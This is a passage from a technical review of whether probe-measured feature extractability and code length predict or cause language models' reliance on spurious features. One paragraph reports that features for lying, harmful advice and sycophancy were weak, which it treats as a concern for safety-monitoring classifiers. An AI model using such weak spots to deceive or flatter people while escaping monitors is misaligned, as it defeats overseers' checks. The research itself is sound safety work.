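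Reversing the correlation in the training data does not change which feature the probe relies on. The probe's direction becomes **u** − **v**, but the scores on conflicting passages still depend on ‖**u**‖² − ‖**v**‖². This agrees with the experiment, where nearly all the changes caused by reversing the correlation occurred in fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to recognise mood, but when confidence was paired with sadness instead, it learned to recognise confidence.

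The derivation also shows that a probe trained on two features together can follow one much more often than the other, even when each feature alone gives almost perfect probe accuracy. Suppose **u** and **v** are perpendicular and have lengths 8 and 6, and representations vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe trained on A alone would be 99.997% accurate, and one trained on B alone 99.87%. A probe trained on both together would follow A on 92% of the conflicting passages.

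The formula is only approximate for ordinary linear probes. It assumes that features add without interacting and that averaging activations over a passage loses nothing important. If representations vary more in some directions than others, a probe will usually measure each activation difference relative to the variation in its direction. The cancellation still works, but a large difference counts for less in a direction with high variation.

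### Where fine-tuning departs from the probe

In fine-tuning, activation differences averaged over the passage were a weaker predictor of feature strength, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Measuring the differences at the answer token raised the correlation to 0.85. With 37 features, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.38 to 0.79 for the passage average and 0.73 to 0.92 for the answer token. Both measurements came from the frozen model, so much of the passage average's weakness may come from where the differences were measured rather than from freezing the model.

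Averaging activations over a passage can hide a feature that appears in only one place. If a random string changes the activation of one token in 200 by 10 units and affects nothing else, it changes the passage average by 0.05. If writing in Spanish changes every token by 1 unit in the same direction, it changes the average by 1. But the model can still learn to attend to the random string and carry the information to its answer. The researchers suggest this may explain why inserted marks were stronger in fine-tuning than expected from their activation differences, although they did not establish the mechanism.

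Fine-tuning and frozen probes also differed in two further experiments. In one, the researchers told the model which feature to use, for example by asking it to classify passages by how many numbers they contained. This usually made the fine-tuned model favour the named feature more, but hardly affected the passage probe, even though the instruction came before the passage and could influence how the model represented it.

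The other experiment made the losing feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence in a deceptive passage into an obvious lie. The margin moved towards that feature by an average of 3.7 in fine-tuning but 0.22 in the probe. The change reversed 58% of the closest fine-tuning contests, compared with one of 663 probe contests. A forecast from a frozen probe could miss both effects.

The layer a probe reads can also change the ranking. The language feature was strong in the early layers, strongest in the last ones, and much weaker in the middle. The feature for whether a passage argued for a position showed the opposite pattern. Most other features kept roughly the same rank across layers.

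Rankings were similar across models, especially for probes. On a sample of 100 pairs, probe rankings from Qwen3-1.7B had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with those from four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. Agreement between probes on different models is poor evidence that any of them forecasts fine-tuning, because a probe can give nearly the same ranking in every model and still miss part of what affects fine-tuning.

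Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest features, which is a concern for classifiers used in safety monitoring. All the safety-related features, particularly harmful advice, were stronger in fine-tuning when the researchers used a model with 27 billion parameters, but most remained relatively weak.

Measuring each feature by a single strength also has limits when two features are about equally strong. In those cases, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every input and so used neither feature. Repeating the training sometimes changed which feature the model used.

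AI systems wrote and ran much of the code, and the researchers spot-checked it but did not review it in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but that there is around an 80% chance that the overall story is correct. They worry most about the automated process that generated the passages. They tested some alternative explanations and found that passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner about as well as guessing. A predictor based only on word counts was right about 67% of the time, which they attribute to features, such as language and code, that naturally change the vocabulary.

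### Code lengths from frozen and retrained probes

Lovering and colleagues' correlations show that code lengths from a retrained network can forecast how much a model relies on a feature. Because frozen probes and fine-tuning give different results, these correlations don't show that code lengths from a probe on frozen representations can do the same.

Online code length can reflect either how a whole network learns or what a linear classifier can learn from the network's existing representations. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) calculates it with whole sequence-to-sequence networks to find which of two possible rules a network learns more readily. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) calculates it with a linear probe to measure how easily biases, such as word overlap and negation words, can be extracted from a model's representations.

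A frozen probe takes less compute than retraining the network and would make the forecasts by Lovering and colleagues less circular. However, it cannot learn to direct the network's attention to a cue that the network's representations barely encode.

The Redwood study did not test description length or Bayesian evidence, so its correlation of 0.63 does not show how well either measure works with frozen probes. Activation differences can rank features differently from code lengths. In the earlier example of two linear probes, the tense feature has an activation difference of 0.2, because its single entry is either 0.1 or −0.1. The arbitrary word list is stronger by this measure, with a difference of 0.5. But a probe needs far fewer examples to learn tense, so tense should have the shorter online code.

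A direct test would calculate code lengths for the same 37 features with frozen probes at both the passage and the answer token, and with the whole network retrained. The researchers could then compare all three sets of code lengths with the fine-tuning strengths they already have. No published study appears to have done this.

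## How the amount of data changes the ranking of features

Even when a researcher uses the same probe for both features, their order can depend on the number of labels. Suppose a probe predicts feature A at a cost of 0.30 bits per label from the start and never improves. Feature B costs 1 bit per label for the first 200 labels, which is no better than guessing, and 0.05 bits per label after that. With *N* labels, where *N* is at least 200, the total code lengths are

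*L*(A) = 0.30*N*

*L*(B) = 200 + 0.05(*N* − 200) = 190 + 0.05*N*

The totals are equal at *N* = 190/0.25 = 760, where both features take 228 bits.

| Labels | A, total bits | B, total bits | A, latest loss per label | B, latest loss per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 100 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 400 | 120 | 210 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 760 | 228 | 228 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 290 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

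The ranking by latest loss changes at 200 labels, but the ranking by total code length does not change until 760. Between 200 and 760 labels, the probe for B predicts better but still has a longer code, because the total includes the first 200 labels, on which it predicted worse.

Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this the catch-up phenomenon. They compared two models that predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time, one using only the previous character and the other using the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of about 40,000 bits. The other model predicted better from then on, but its total code length did not become shorter than the simpler model's until about 310,000 characters.

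A probe may need many examples to learn a feature that consists of many separate cases. Donoway and colleagues model this with the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set. For 50 equally common cases, the average is about 225 draws. A probe that must learn each case separately can't reliably predict the feature for cases it hasn't seen.

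### The loss-data curve

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that several measures come from a single curve, *L*(*n*), which is a probe's expected loss on new inputs after training on *n* examples. The usual validation score, if measured as loss instead of accuracy, is the height of the curve at one value of *n*. The online code length is the area under the curve from 0 to *n*. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible probe, the height of the curve approaches the uncertainty about the feature that remains once the representation is known.

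Whitney and colleagues wanted to choose the best representation for a task, but the same curves can be used to compare features within one representation. They object that both the slice and the area depend on *n*, which is often just the size of the available dataset. Both measures produce a ranking even when *n* is too small for any probe to have learned the task.

A parity task illustrates the problem. The label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a binary input is odd or even. One representation is the correct label with 10% of its values flipped at random, and the other is the raw input. A probe that copies the noisy labels is 90% accurate from the start but never improves. A probe that solves the raw inputs as a system of equations starts at chance accuracy and becomes perfect once it has enough independent examples. For inputs of 100 digits, it needs just over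 100 examples, and the raw input's total code length falls below that of the noisy labels after about 215. This crossing point depends on the learner, because long parities are much harder for ordinary neural networks to learn than for an equation solver.

Early difficulties can also leave a probe with a longer total code long after they have stopped affecting its predictions. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) superimposed three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 images, networks given only the red channel performed almost the same as networks given all three. But the red-only network's code was about 430 bits shorter, mostly because it did better on the first 2,000 or so images.

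When two features reach the same final loss, as here, the difference between their code lengths stops growing. The ratio of two features' code lengths approaches the ratio of their final losses, which is 1 if the losses are equal and above zero. A's code length divided by B's is 0.3 at 200 labels and 4.3 at 10,000, and it approaches 6. In a study that uses ratios, early learning therefore has less influence as the dataset grows.

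### Fixing the loss instead of the dataset size

Whitney and colleagues propose that the researcher choose a loss level ε that counts as success, and then measure how hard it is for a probe to reach it. Their first measure, surplus description length, adds up the loss above that level:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, *L*(*i*) − ε), summed over *i* = 1, 2, 3, …

Their second, ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of examples that brings the loss down to the level:

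SC(ε) = min {*n* : *L*(*n*) ≤ ε}

For the two features above, the measures give these results:

| Loss level ε | A, surplus bits | B, surplus bits | A, examples needed | B, examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Never | Never |
| 0.1 | Unlimited | 180 | Never | 200 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 200 |

The order of A and B changes at a level of 0.30 bits, which is the loss of the probe for A. At a level of 0.1, B has a surplus of 0.9 bits on each of its first 200 labels, for a total of 180 bits. A has a surplus of 0.2 bits on every label, so it never meets the level and its total grows without limit. At 0.4, A meets the level from the first label, while B has a surplus of 0.6 bits on each of its first 200 labels, for a total of 120 bits.

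The ranking therefore depends on the chosen loss, ε, instead of the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues see this as an improvement because the researcher has to choose the loss openly. They suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as ε. Someone building a product could instead use the accuracy the product needs. Neither suggestion suits a forecast of reliance very well, because a developer usually knows how many fine-tuning examples there will be but has no required loss for each feature.

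The new measures have the advantage of showing when there is too little data. If the probe's loss has not fallen to ε by the end of the dataset, the measured surplus is only a lower bound. With 500 labels and ε set to 0.1, the surplus is at least 100 bits for A and 180 bits for B, so their order is still unknown. With 1,000 labels, the surplus for A is at least 200 bits, so B ranks as easier.

Donoway and colleagues' excess description length does not require unlimited data, but it measures only what the probe has learned so far. With 150 labels, it is zero for both A and B, since neither probe has improved. With more than 200 labels, it is still zero for A but 190 bits for B. A low value can therefore mean either that a feature is easy or that the probe has not begun to learn it.

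### Reversals in digits and parts of speech

Whitney and colleagues first tested the measures on handwritten digits, using probes with two hidden layers. They compared three representations: the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the raw pixels, and an eight-number summary from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits). The table gives loss per example and the other quantities as totals in the same unit.

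| Measure | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Code length, 60 examples | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Loss, 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Code length, 31,936 examples | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Surplus at a level of 0.1 | 261 | 1,837 | Over 1,705 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | Over 31,936 |

The autoencoder was best with 60 examples, and the photograph network with 31,936. The last two columns also show the catch-up phenomenon. With 31,936 examples, raw pixels gave a lower loss than the autoencoder but still had a slightly longer code. If the losses stayed at those levels, raw pixels would have the shorter code after a few thousand more examples. The surplus does not show which of these two representations is better, because the autoencoder's value was only a lower bound.

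The second experiment used the part-of-speech task and the ELMo layers from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. With 461 labelled words, the context-free layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885, compared with 1,009 for layer 1. Layer 0 probably did better with little data because a word's identity is a good first clue to its part of speech. With 474,838 words, context gave layer 1 the advantage, with a code of 52,649 compared with 92,403 for layer 0.

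The surplus also differed more between the two upper layers than the code length did. At a level of 0.1, the surplus was about 2.6 times as large for layer 2 as for layer 1, while the code was only 24% longer. Much of the code length came from loss that remained after learning, most of which the surplus excludes.

Learning curves do not always cross, however. In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained many image networks on datasets ranging from a few examples per class to the full training set. Among sufficiently large networks, they found no two architectures whose curves clearly crossed. They suggest that a small sample may be enough to choose between such architectures.

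That result compares architectures on one task, whereas Whitney and colleagues compared representations with one type of probe. Bornschein, Visin and Osindero excluded logistic regression from their hypothesis because it cannot express every possible rule, even when made larger. A linear probe trained with the usual loss is a logistic regression, so their result does not show that rankings from linear probes will stay the same as the data grows.

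### Block schedules and overconfident probes

The online code can be longer than the uniform code when its first probes train on very few labels. In the number-sequence experiment by Lovering and colleagues, the first block held 0.1% of the data, so the first probe trained on 200 labels. The code for whether the first number equals the last was the longest, at 398 kilobits, almost twice the length of the uniform code.

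This is an average of about 2 bits per label, whereas a probe that always gives both labels a probability of 1/2 needs 1 bit. A probe that picks a label at random and gives it a probability of 15/16 needs 0.09 bits when the label is correct and 4 bits when it is wrong, for an average of 2.05. Overfitting the small early blocks can make a probe overconfident in this way.

The sender could avoid the extra length by switching between models, as Blier and Ollivier did, and using the uniform code until the probe became useful. The 398-kilobit code and the 242-kilobit code (for a repeated number anywhere in the sequence) would then both fall to 200 kilobits or less, and the published totals are not enough to tell which would be longer. Both targets would very probably remain much harder to read than the spurious feature, whose code took less than half a kilobit.

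The English experiments may have had the same problem. The fine-tuning sets began with 2,000 sentences, for which the uniform code takes 2,000 bits, but BERT's codes for two of the spurious features were 3,200 and 3,421 bits. Either the probing sets were larger than the fine-tuning sets or overconfidence added bits to these codes. Lengthening the code of a feature that is already the hardest has little effect on a rank correlation, but it can change a ratio or difference a lot.

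Temperature calibration is a less drastic remedy than switching to the uniform code. The researcher multiplies the probe's outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities, and chooses that number to minimise the loss on held-out labels. A number between 0 and 1 moves overconfident predictions towards 50–50 without changing which answer gets the highest probability. *Small Data, Big Decisions* applied this to a large network trained on small parts of ImageNet. Without calibration, the loss on new images rose sharply during training, although the error rate stayed nearly flat. Calibration kept the loss stable. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same method to control overfitting at the start of an online code.

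But calibration uses some of the labels. The usual split reserves 10% for it, so a probe with a block of 200 labels has 20 for calibration. Bornschein, Li and Hutter avoid a separate calibration set by scoring each new batch, then using it to adjust the calibration, and then training on it.

They also tested alternatives to retraining the network from scratch after each block. Over a wide range of computing budgets, training continuously on new examples while repeatedly revisiting old ones gave the shortest codes. Their best code for CIFAR-10 took 32 kilobits, compared with the 45 that Blier and Ollivier got by retraining between blocks. Some of the improvement came from other changes. With one architecture, adding calibration, softer training labels and standardised weights shortened the code from 47 to 34 kilobits.

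Changing the training procedure can alter a code length by more than a quarter, even when the data stay the same. Researchers should use the same procedure for both features, but the comparison may still be unfair because a technique may help with one feature more than the other. Donoway and colleagues give the example of a high learning rate, which may improve the final model but worsen the early predictions.

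### Predicting when a network will switch

Marty and colleagues turned the dependence on data into a forecast of reliance. Written as a formula, their assumption is that a network trained on *N* examples uses the rule *p* with the smallest

*J*(*p*, *N*) = *M*(*p*) + *N* × ℓ(*p*)

where *M*(*p*) is the model cost in bits and ℓ(*p*) is the average loss per training label. On a graph of *J* against *N*, each rule is a straight line that starts at *M* and rises with slope ℓ. The crossing example has the same form, with *M* = 0 and ℓ = 0.30 for A, and *M* = 190 and ℓ = 0.05 for B. Here, however, ℓ measures how well a rule predicts the task's labels, whereas the losses for A and B measured how well a probe predicted each feature.

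When a simple rule and a more complex but more accurate one compete, the network should switch at

*N*\* = (*M*(complex) − *M*(simple)) / (ℓ(simple) − ℓ(complex))

The task was to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones. In one group of images, digits labelled small were green and those labelled large were red. In the other, the colours were reversed. The researchers made colour more or less predictive by changing the sizes of the groups.

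In the first detailed example, a quarter of the images came from the second group, so colour matched the label 75% of the time. The best prediction from colour alone has a loss of 0.81 bits per label. Shape determined the label exactly, so networks switched to using shape when trained on enough data.

The second example included a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge of the image. Each group had its own set of 50 random patterns. The watermark revealed only which group an image came from, but the group and the colour together determined the label. The groups were the same size, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the digits, so a network that used only shape could not exceed 85% accuracy or get its loss below 0.61 bits per label.

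The watermark and colour together could predict even the flipped labels perfectly, but only if the network learned 100 arbitrary patterns. It would need about 519 images on average to see every pattern at least once. With enough data, networks still switched from shape to the watermark. If both rules reach their lowest possible loss, each additional 1,000 bits needed to encode the watermark rule delays this switch by about 1,640 images. However, a network that relies on the watermark would fail on images with new patterns.

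A network can therefore rely on the target feature only within a limited range of dataset sizes. With less data, it uses an easier shortcut, and with more data, it uses a harder but more predictive one. A developer who adds data to stop the network from using a simple shortcut may eventually cause it to use a complex one.

Marty and colleagues estimated *M* from online codes, as described earlier, using images in which they had shuffled everything except the feature in question. To estimate ℓ, they tested the resulting network on images from the original task.

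They also allowed for rules that a network has only partly learned. Without such rules, the predicted switch in the earlier example from colour (50 bits and a loss of 0.4) to fully learned shape (290 bits and a loss of 0.1) comes at 800 examples. If a rough version of the shape rule takes 120 bits and has a loss of 0.3, it overtakes colour at (120 − 50)/(0.4 − 0.3) = 700 examples, so the predicted switch to shape comes 100 examples earlier. The full rule overtakes the rough one at 850.

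The researchers recorded a switch when shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. They varied how well colour and shape predicted the label, and used between 1 and 100 watermark patterns per group. The switch away from a feature came sooner when that feature was less reliable. Across all these settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. In the paper's plots, the points also lie close to the line where the two are equal. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because it could be just as high if every prediction were wrong by the same factor.

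The networks started from random weights and were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Marty and colleagues chose a simple task because each point on a learning curve requires training new networks. The task also let them shuffle each feature separately, which is rarely possible with natural text or photographs. Their theory treats the features as separate alternatives, but real networks can combine them, which would explain why the observed switches were gradual.

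### From dataset size to counterexamples

The same rule suggests how dataset size and counterexample rate might combine in language models. Take the training sets that Lovering and colleagues used, in which a share *c* of the sentences has only the spurious feature and the rest divide equally between sentences with both features and sentences with neither. Among sentences with the spurious feature, the share of counterexamples is 2*c*/(1 + *c*). The best prediction from that feature alone has an average loss of

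ℓ(spurious) = ((1 + *c*)/2) × *h*(2*c*/(1 + *c*))

where *h*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *q*. The target predicts every label, so its loss is zero. A model should then prefer the target once *N* × ℓ(spurious) exceeds the target's extra model cost.

| Counterexample rate | Loss per sentence | Total, 2,000 sentences | Total, 20,000 sentences |
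|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.010 bits | 21 bits | 208 bits |
| 1% | 0.071 bits | 142 bits | 1,417 bits |
| 5% | 0.238 bits | 476 bits | 4,764 bits |

In one pair testing subject-verb agreement against sentence length, BERT's code lengths were 183 bits for the target feature and 94 for the spurious one. If these approximate the bits needed to encode a model that uses each feature, the target needs 89 more. With 2,000 sentences, a counterexample rate of 0.1% would be too low, but 1% would be enough. With 20,000, 0.1% would be enough. In a pair testing missing objects against sentence length, the gap was 415 bits, so the 5% rate would be needed with 2,000 sentences but only 1% with 20,000.

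No published study appears to have tested this calculation. Its key prediction is that the same counterexample rate should work better in a larger dataset. Lovering and colleagues could not test this prediction because they varied the rate but kept the total number of sentences fixed.

### Choosing a dataset size for the measurement

A sensible rule is to measure extractability with about as much data as fine-tuning will use. Whitney and colleagues accept that measuring at a single dataset size may be reasonable when no more data will be available, and a developer about to fine-tune is in a similar position. Marty and colleagues provide the strongest support, since their networks relied on a different feature when only the amount of data changed.

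The evidence for pretrained networks is much weaker. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining may make complex features easy enough to extract that a network uses them even with little data, so we can't assume that switching points measured in untrained networks apply to pretrained ones. Fine-tuning also often repeats the same examples several times, whereas the online code counts each label once. And the total number of training examples may not be the right quantity to match. For example, a fine-tuning set of 2,000 sentences with a counterexample rate of 1% has only 20 sentences that show the spurious feature without the target, while a probe for the target may see many more.

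Matching the size also does not determine which measure to use. With 400 labels in the crossing example, A ranks higher by the total and B ranks higher by the latest loss. Marty and colleagues' successful forecast is some evidence for including the losses from early in learning, but they did not compare it with a forecast based on the latest loss.

A researcher can reduce these uncertainties by plotting each feature's whole loss-data curve up to the planned size and somewhat beyond. Whitney and colleagues report that their software produces these curves in about two minutes on one graphics processor, although the larger part-of-speech experiment took about an hour. If one feature has the lower loss at every size, the slice, the area and both of Whitney and colleagues' measures can never rank the other as easier. If the curves cross near the planned size, a forecast from any one of these measures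 gives little reason for confidence.

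## Whether ease of extraction causes reliance

Extractability could forecast reliance without causing it. For example, if a feature often helped a language model predict words in pretraining, the model may both represent it clearly and already connect it to its outputs. Fine-tuning might then make use of that connection rather than how clearly the feature is represented. If so, a developer who makes the feature easier or harder to read may not change how much the model relies on it.

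The causal argument runs as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, some features are easier to extract than others.
2. When several features predict the training labels, training favours those that are cheap to read.
3. Making a feature easier to extract, without changing how well it predicts the labels, therefore makes the network rely on it more.

Measurements on pretrained networks strongly support the claim that some features are easier to extract than others. Gradient starvation is one reason training might favour the easier ones, at least in simple networks. But the correlations that Lovering and colleagues found cannot establish that changing a feature's ease of extraction would change how much a network relies on it. They compared different features, such as sentence length and the presence of a singular noun before the verb, which differ in much more than their code lengths.

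### Changing ease but not predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, came closest to a direct intervention. They generated inputs from two numerical features, a "core" feature and a less reliable "shortcut", and controlled two properties of each feature.

A feature's predictivity is how often the sign of its value matches the label, which is +1 or −1. Its values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +*μ* or −*μ*, depending on the label. A predictivity of 90% requires *μ* = 1.28, and 85% requires *μ* = 1.04. The core feature always had a predictivity of 90%.

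Availability is how easily a network can extract a feature. The researchers mostly varied it by amplification, which multiplies the feature's value by a constant *a* before adding it to the input along a random direction. Amplification leaves the information in the input unchanged, since a learner could undo it by dividing by *a*. In other experiments, they made a feature harder to recover by passing it through layers of a random network.

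To measure reliance, they tested each trained network on 900 combinations of feature values. For each feature, they calculated the absolute difference between the share of answers that matched its sign and the share that did not. They then subtracted the core feature's value from the shortcut's to get reliance on the shortcut, which is 1 if the network follows only the shortcut and −1 if it follows only the core feature.

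Even a statistically optimal classifier would make some use of an informative shortcut, so the researchers subtracted its reliance from the model's and called the difference shortcut bias. When the shortcut has 85% predictivity and the features have the study's usual correlation of 0.6, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut, and its reliance is about −0.67.

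The main network had eight layers of 128 units and trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, it relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it was biased towards the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive than the core feature, with a bias of 0.53 in one example. A network with a positive bias can still follow the core feature more than the shortcut. At 85% predictivity, a bias of 0.53 would put reliance at about −0.14, which means slightly more reliance on the core feature.

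When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased toward it. Networks without nonlinear units showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The researchers changed only a feature's scale and kept the labels and the information the same, so these results show that ease of extraction can cause reliance, at least when the ease comes from scale.

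### Why linear networks differ

The researchers also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

*a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂

so availability can compensate for lower predictivity. A shortcut with 85% predictivity would overtake a core feature with 90% once its amplification was 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times as large. The derivation replaces the ReLU calculation with a quadratic approximation and assumes little random variation in the features. It gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size.

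The same analysis shows no bias in linear networks. This seems to conflict with the results of the contests in the Redwood Research study, where frozen linear probes followed the feature with the larger activation difference. The training data probably explain the difference in results. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features that sometimes disagreed, so one linear rule predicted the labels best whatever the scale of the features, and a linear network could learn it with enough training. In the Redwood contests, the two features always agreed in training, so many linear rules fitted the data equally well. Training tends to produce one that relies more on the feature with the larger activation difference.

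### From vectors to images

The same effect appeared in images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle's size increased. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the bias persisted even if the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

They then used photographs of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, and when they removed patches of the background, blurred it or added noise to it. These changes also affected the final layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, even with all the layers below it frozen.

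The photographs are weaker evidence than the artificial vectors because blurring a background or covering most of it may destroy information about whether it shows land or water, which would lower its predictivity as well as its availability. The researchers also did not measure description length, so their experiments do not show how much a given change in it would affect reliance.

### Changing the layers below

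In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) changed a network's internal representation more directly. In one task, they blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit nearly always matched the photograph's class in the skewed version of the data and was random in the clean version. They trained pairs of networks in parallel, with some layers shared, so that one part of a network could learn from clean images while another part learned from skewed ones.

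A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had an error rate of 4.3% on clean test images after training only on clean images, and 25.3% after training only on skewed ones. Almost none of the extra errors appeared when only the final layer was trained on skewed images and the layers below were trained on clean ones. The final layer had the same opportunity to use the digit as before, but its input now came from layers trained on images where the digit was useless.

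This result held for all four network designs on both the digit and bird tasks. In a third task, where hair colour was correlated with gender in photographs of faces, the final layer accounted for up to 17.5% of the extra errors. The experiment supports the causal claim because it changed the representation but not the final layer's training data. It cannot separate the effects of a weaker shortcut and a stronger target feature, since training on clean images probably produced both. This matters less for a claim about relative extractability, although the researchers did not measure extractability with probes.

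In the opposite combination, with the lower layers trained on skewed images and only the final layer on clean ones, ResNet-18's error rate on the digit task rose by about a quarter as much, to roughly 9%. Across the three tasks and four designs, training only the final layer on clean images avoided 67% to 88% of the extra errors. Much of the target information was therefore still readable from the representation, but a final layer trained on skewed images did not use it.

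### Models that encode a bias more and use it less

Debiasing a model usually means training it to rely less on a known spurious feature. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* tested whether debiasing also makes the feature harder to read from the model. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and two similar datasets, with and without several debiasing methods. Most of these methods train a weak model that picks up the bias, then focus the main model's training on examples the weak model gets wrong.

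They then trained linear probes on the fine-tuned representations and calculated the online code length for features such as complete word overlap. The table gives some of the MNLI results. Higher compression means the feature is easier to extract. The last column gives the model's accuracy on pairs from McCoy and colleagues where complete overlap suggests the wrong answer.

| BERT model | Compression of overlap | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
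|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Debiased, lowest compression | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Debiased, highest compression | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

With 18,542 labels, these compressions correspond to about 9,800 bits for the pretrained model, 5,800 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3,800 for the most compressible debiased model. The debiased model followed word overlap much less, even though a probe could learn to detect the overlap more easily from its representations. Strengthening one of the debiasing methods raised compression further. Debiasing had little effect on the compression of nine other linguistic properties, such as tense, so it had not made everything easier to read.

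The researchers also correlated the improvement in behaviour with the increase in compression across debiased models. Six of the seven correlations were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each was calculated from only six to eight models, and the approximate 95% confidence intervals all include zero. The evidence that debiasing increases compression is stronger than the evidence relating that increase to robustness, although a few debiased models on one of the other datasets had lower compression than the ordinary model.

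A possible explanation is that a model needs to detect a misleading feature to correct for it. For example, it might learn to check word order more carefully whenever the two sentences share all their words. The probe would then detect word overlap easily, even though overlap no longer determined the model's answer.

### Before training and after it

These results undermine the inference that a model relies heavily on a feature if the feature is easy to extract after training. They do not refute forecasts made before training. Every model in the comparison started from the same pretrained BERT, where overlap had a compression of 1.9, so a forecast based on that number would have been the same for all of them. The models differed in how they were then trained. The experiment therefore limits the premise that training favours features that are easy to extract, because a different objective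 can make a model rely less on a feature that was just as easy to extract at the start.

Measurements made after training are also open to reverse causation. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the compression of overlap from 1.9 to 3.2, perhaps because the model had begun to use overlap and so represented it more clearly. A measurement made before training cannot result from later reliance, though both could have a common cause.

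Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux fine-tuned BERT on progressively more MNLI pairs and measured how well a supervised linear probe could recover the correct answer. Before fine-tuning, the probe was only 59% accurate on MNLI and 61% accurate on pairs designed to expose shortcuts. After 16,000 examples, it reached 86% and 72%, but the model's own answers to the second group were still no better than chance. They conclude that the shortcuts were absent from the pretrained model and emerged through fine-tuning.

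That conclusion is about whether the model used overlap, not how easily overlap could be extracted. The probe behind it predicted whether one sentence entailed the other. The debiasing study's probe predicted overlap itself, and was 77% accurate on pretrained BERT. The studies used different sizes of BERT and different data, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that overlap was easier to read than entailment before fine-tuning. If the causal account is right, we would expect this in a model that went on to use overlap.

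### A shortcut that lies apart from the task

Even a feature that a probe reads perfectly may have little effect on the answer if the final layer does not respond to its direction. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tested whether the angle between two probes indicates how harmful a shortcut is. One linear probe predicts the task label and the other predicts the shortcut. If their weight vectors are **w**(task) and **w**(shortcut), alignment is

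|**w**(task) · **w**(shortcut)| / (‖**w**(task)‖ ‖**w**(shortcut)‖)

which is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1b, to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. In one version, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A third task used word overlap in MNLI as the shortcut. The shortcut was present, or agreed with the label, in 99% of the training examples.

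In Singh's experiments that also tested a remedy, alignment for capitals was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. Alignment for speaker labels was below 0.01 in both models, although probes could detect the labels almost perfectly. Removing the capitals from the test sentences lowered accuracy by 30 points in Llama and 37 in Gemma, but removing the speaker labels lowered it by only 14 and 12 points. Penalizing alignment during training improved accuracy without the shortcut when that shortcut was capitals or word overlap, but not when it was speaker labels.

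The pattern supports the idea that readability alone does not determine use, but alignment did not consistently predict how much accuracy fell. In a separate set of runs, the plotted alignments for speaker labels and word overlap in Llama covered similar ranges, roughly 0.09 to 0.15, but accuracy fell by 30 points for speaker labels and 15 for word overlap. The gains from the penalty also need replication, because all four were exactly 10.0 percentage points, across two models and two tasks.

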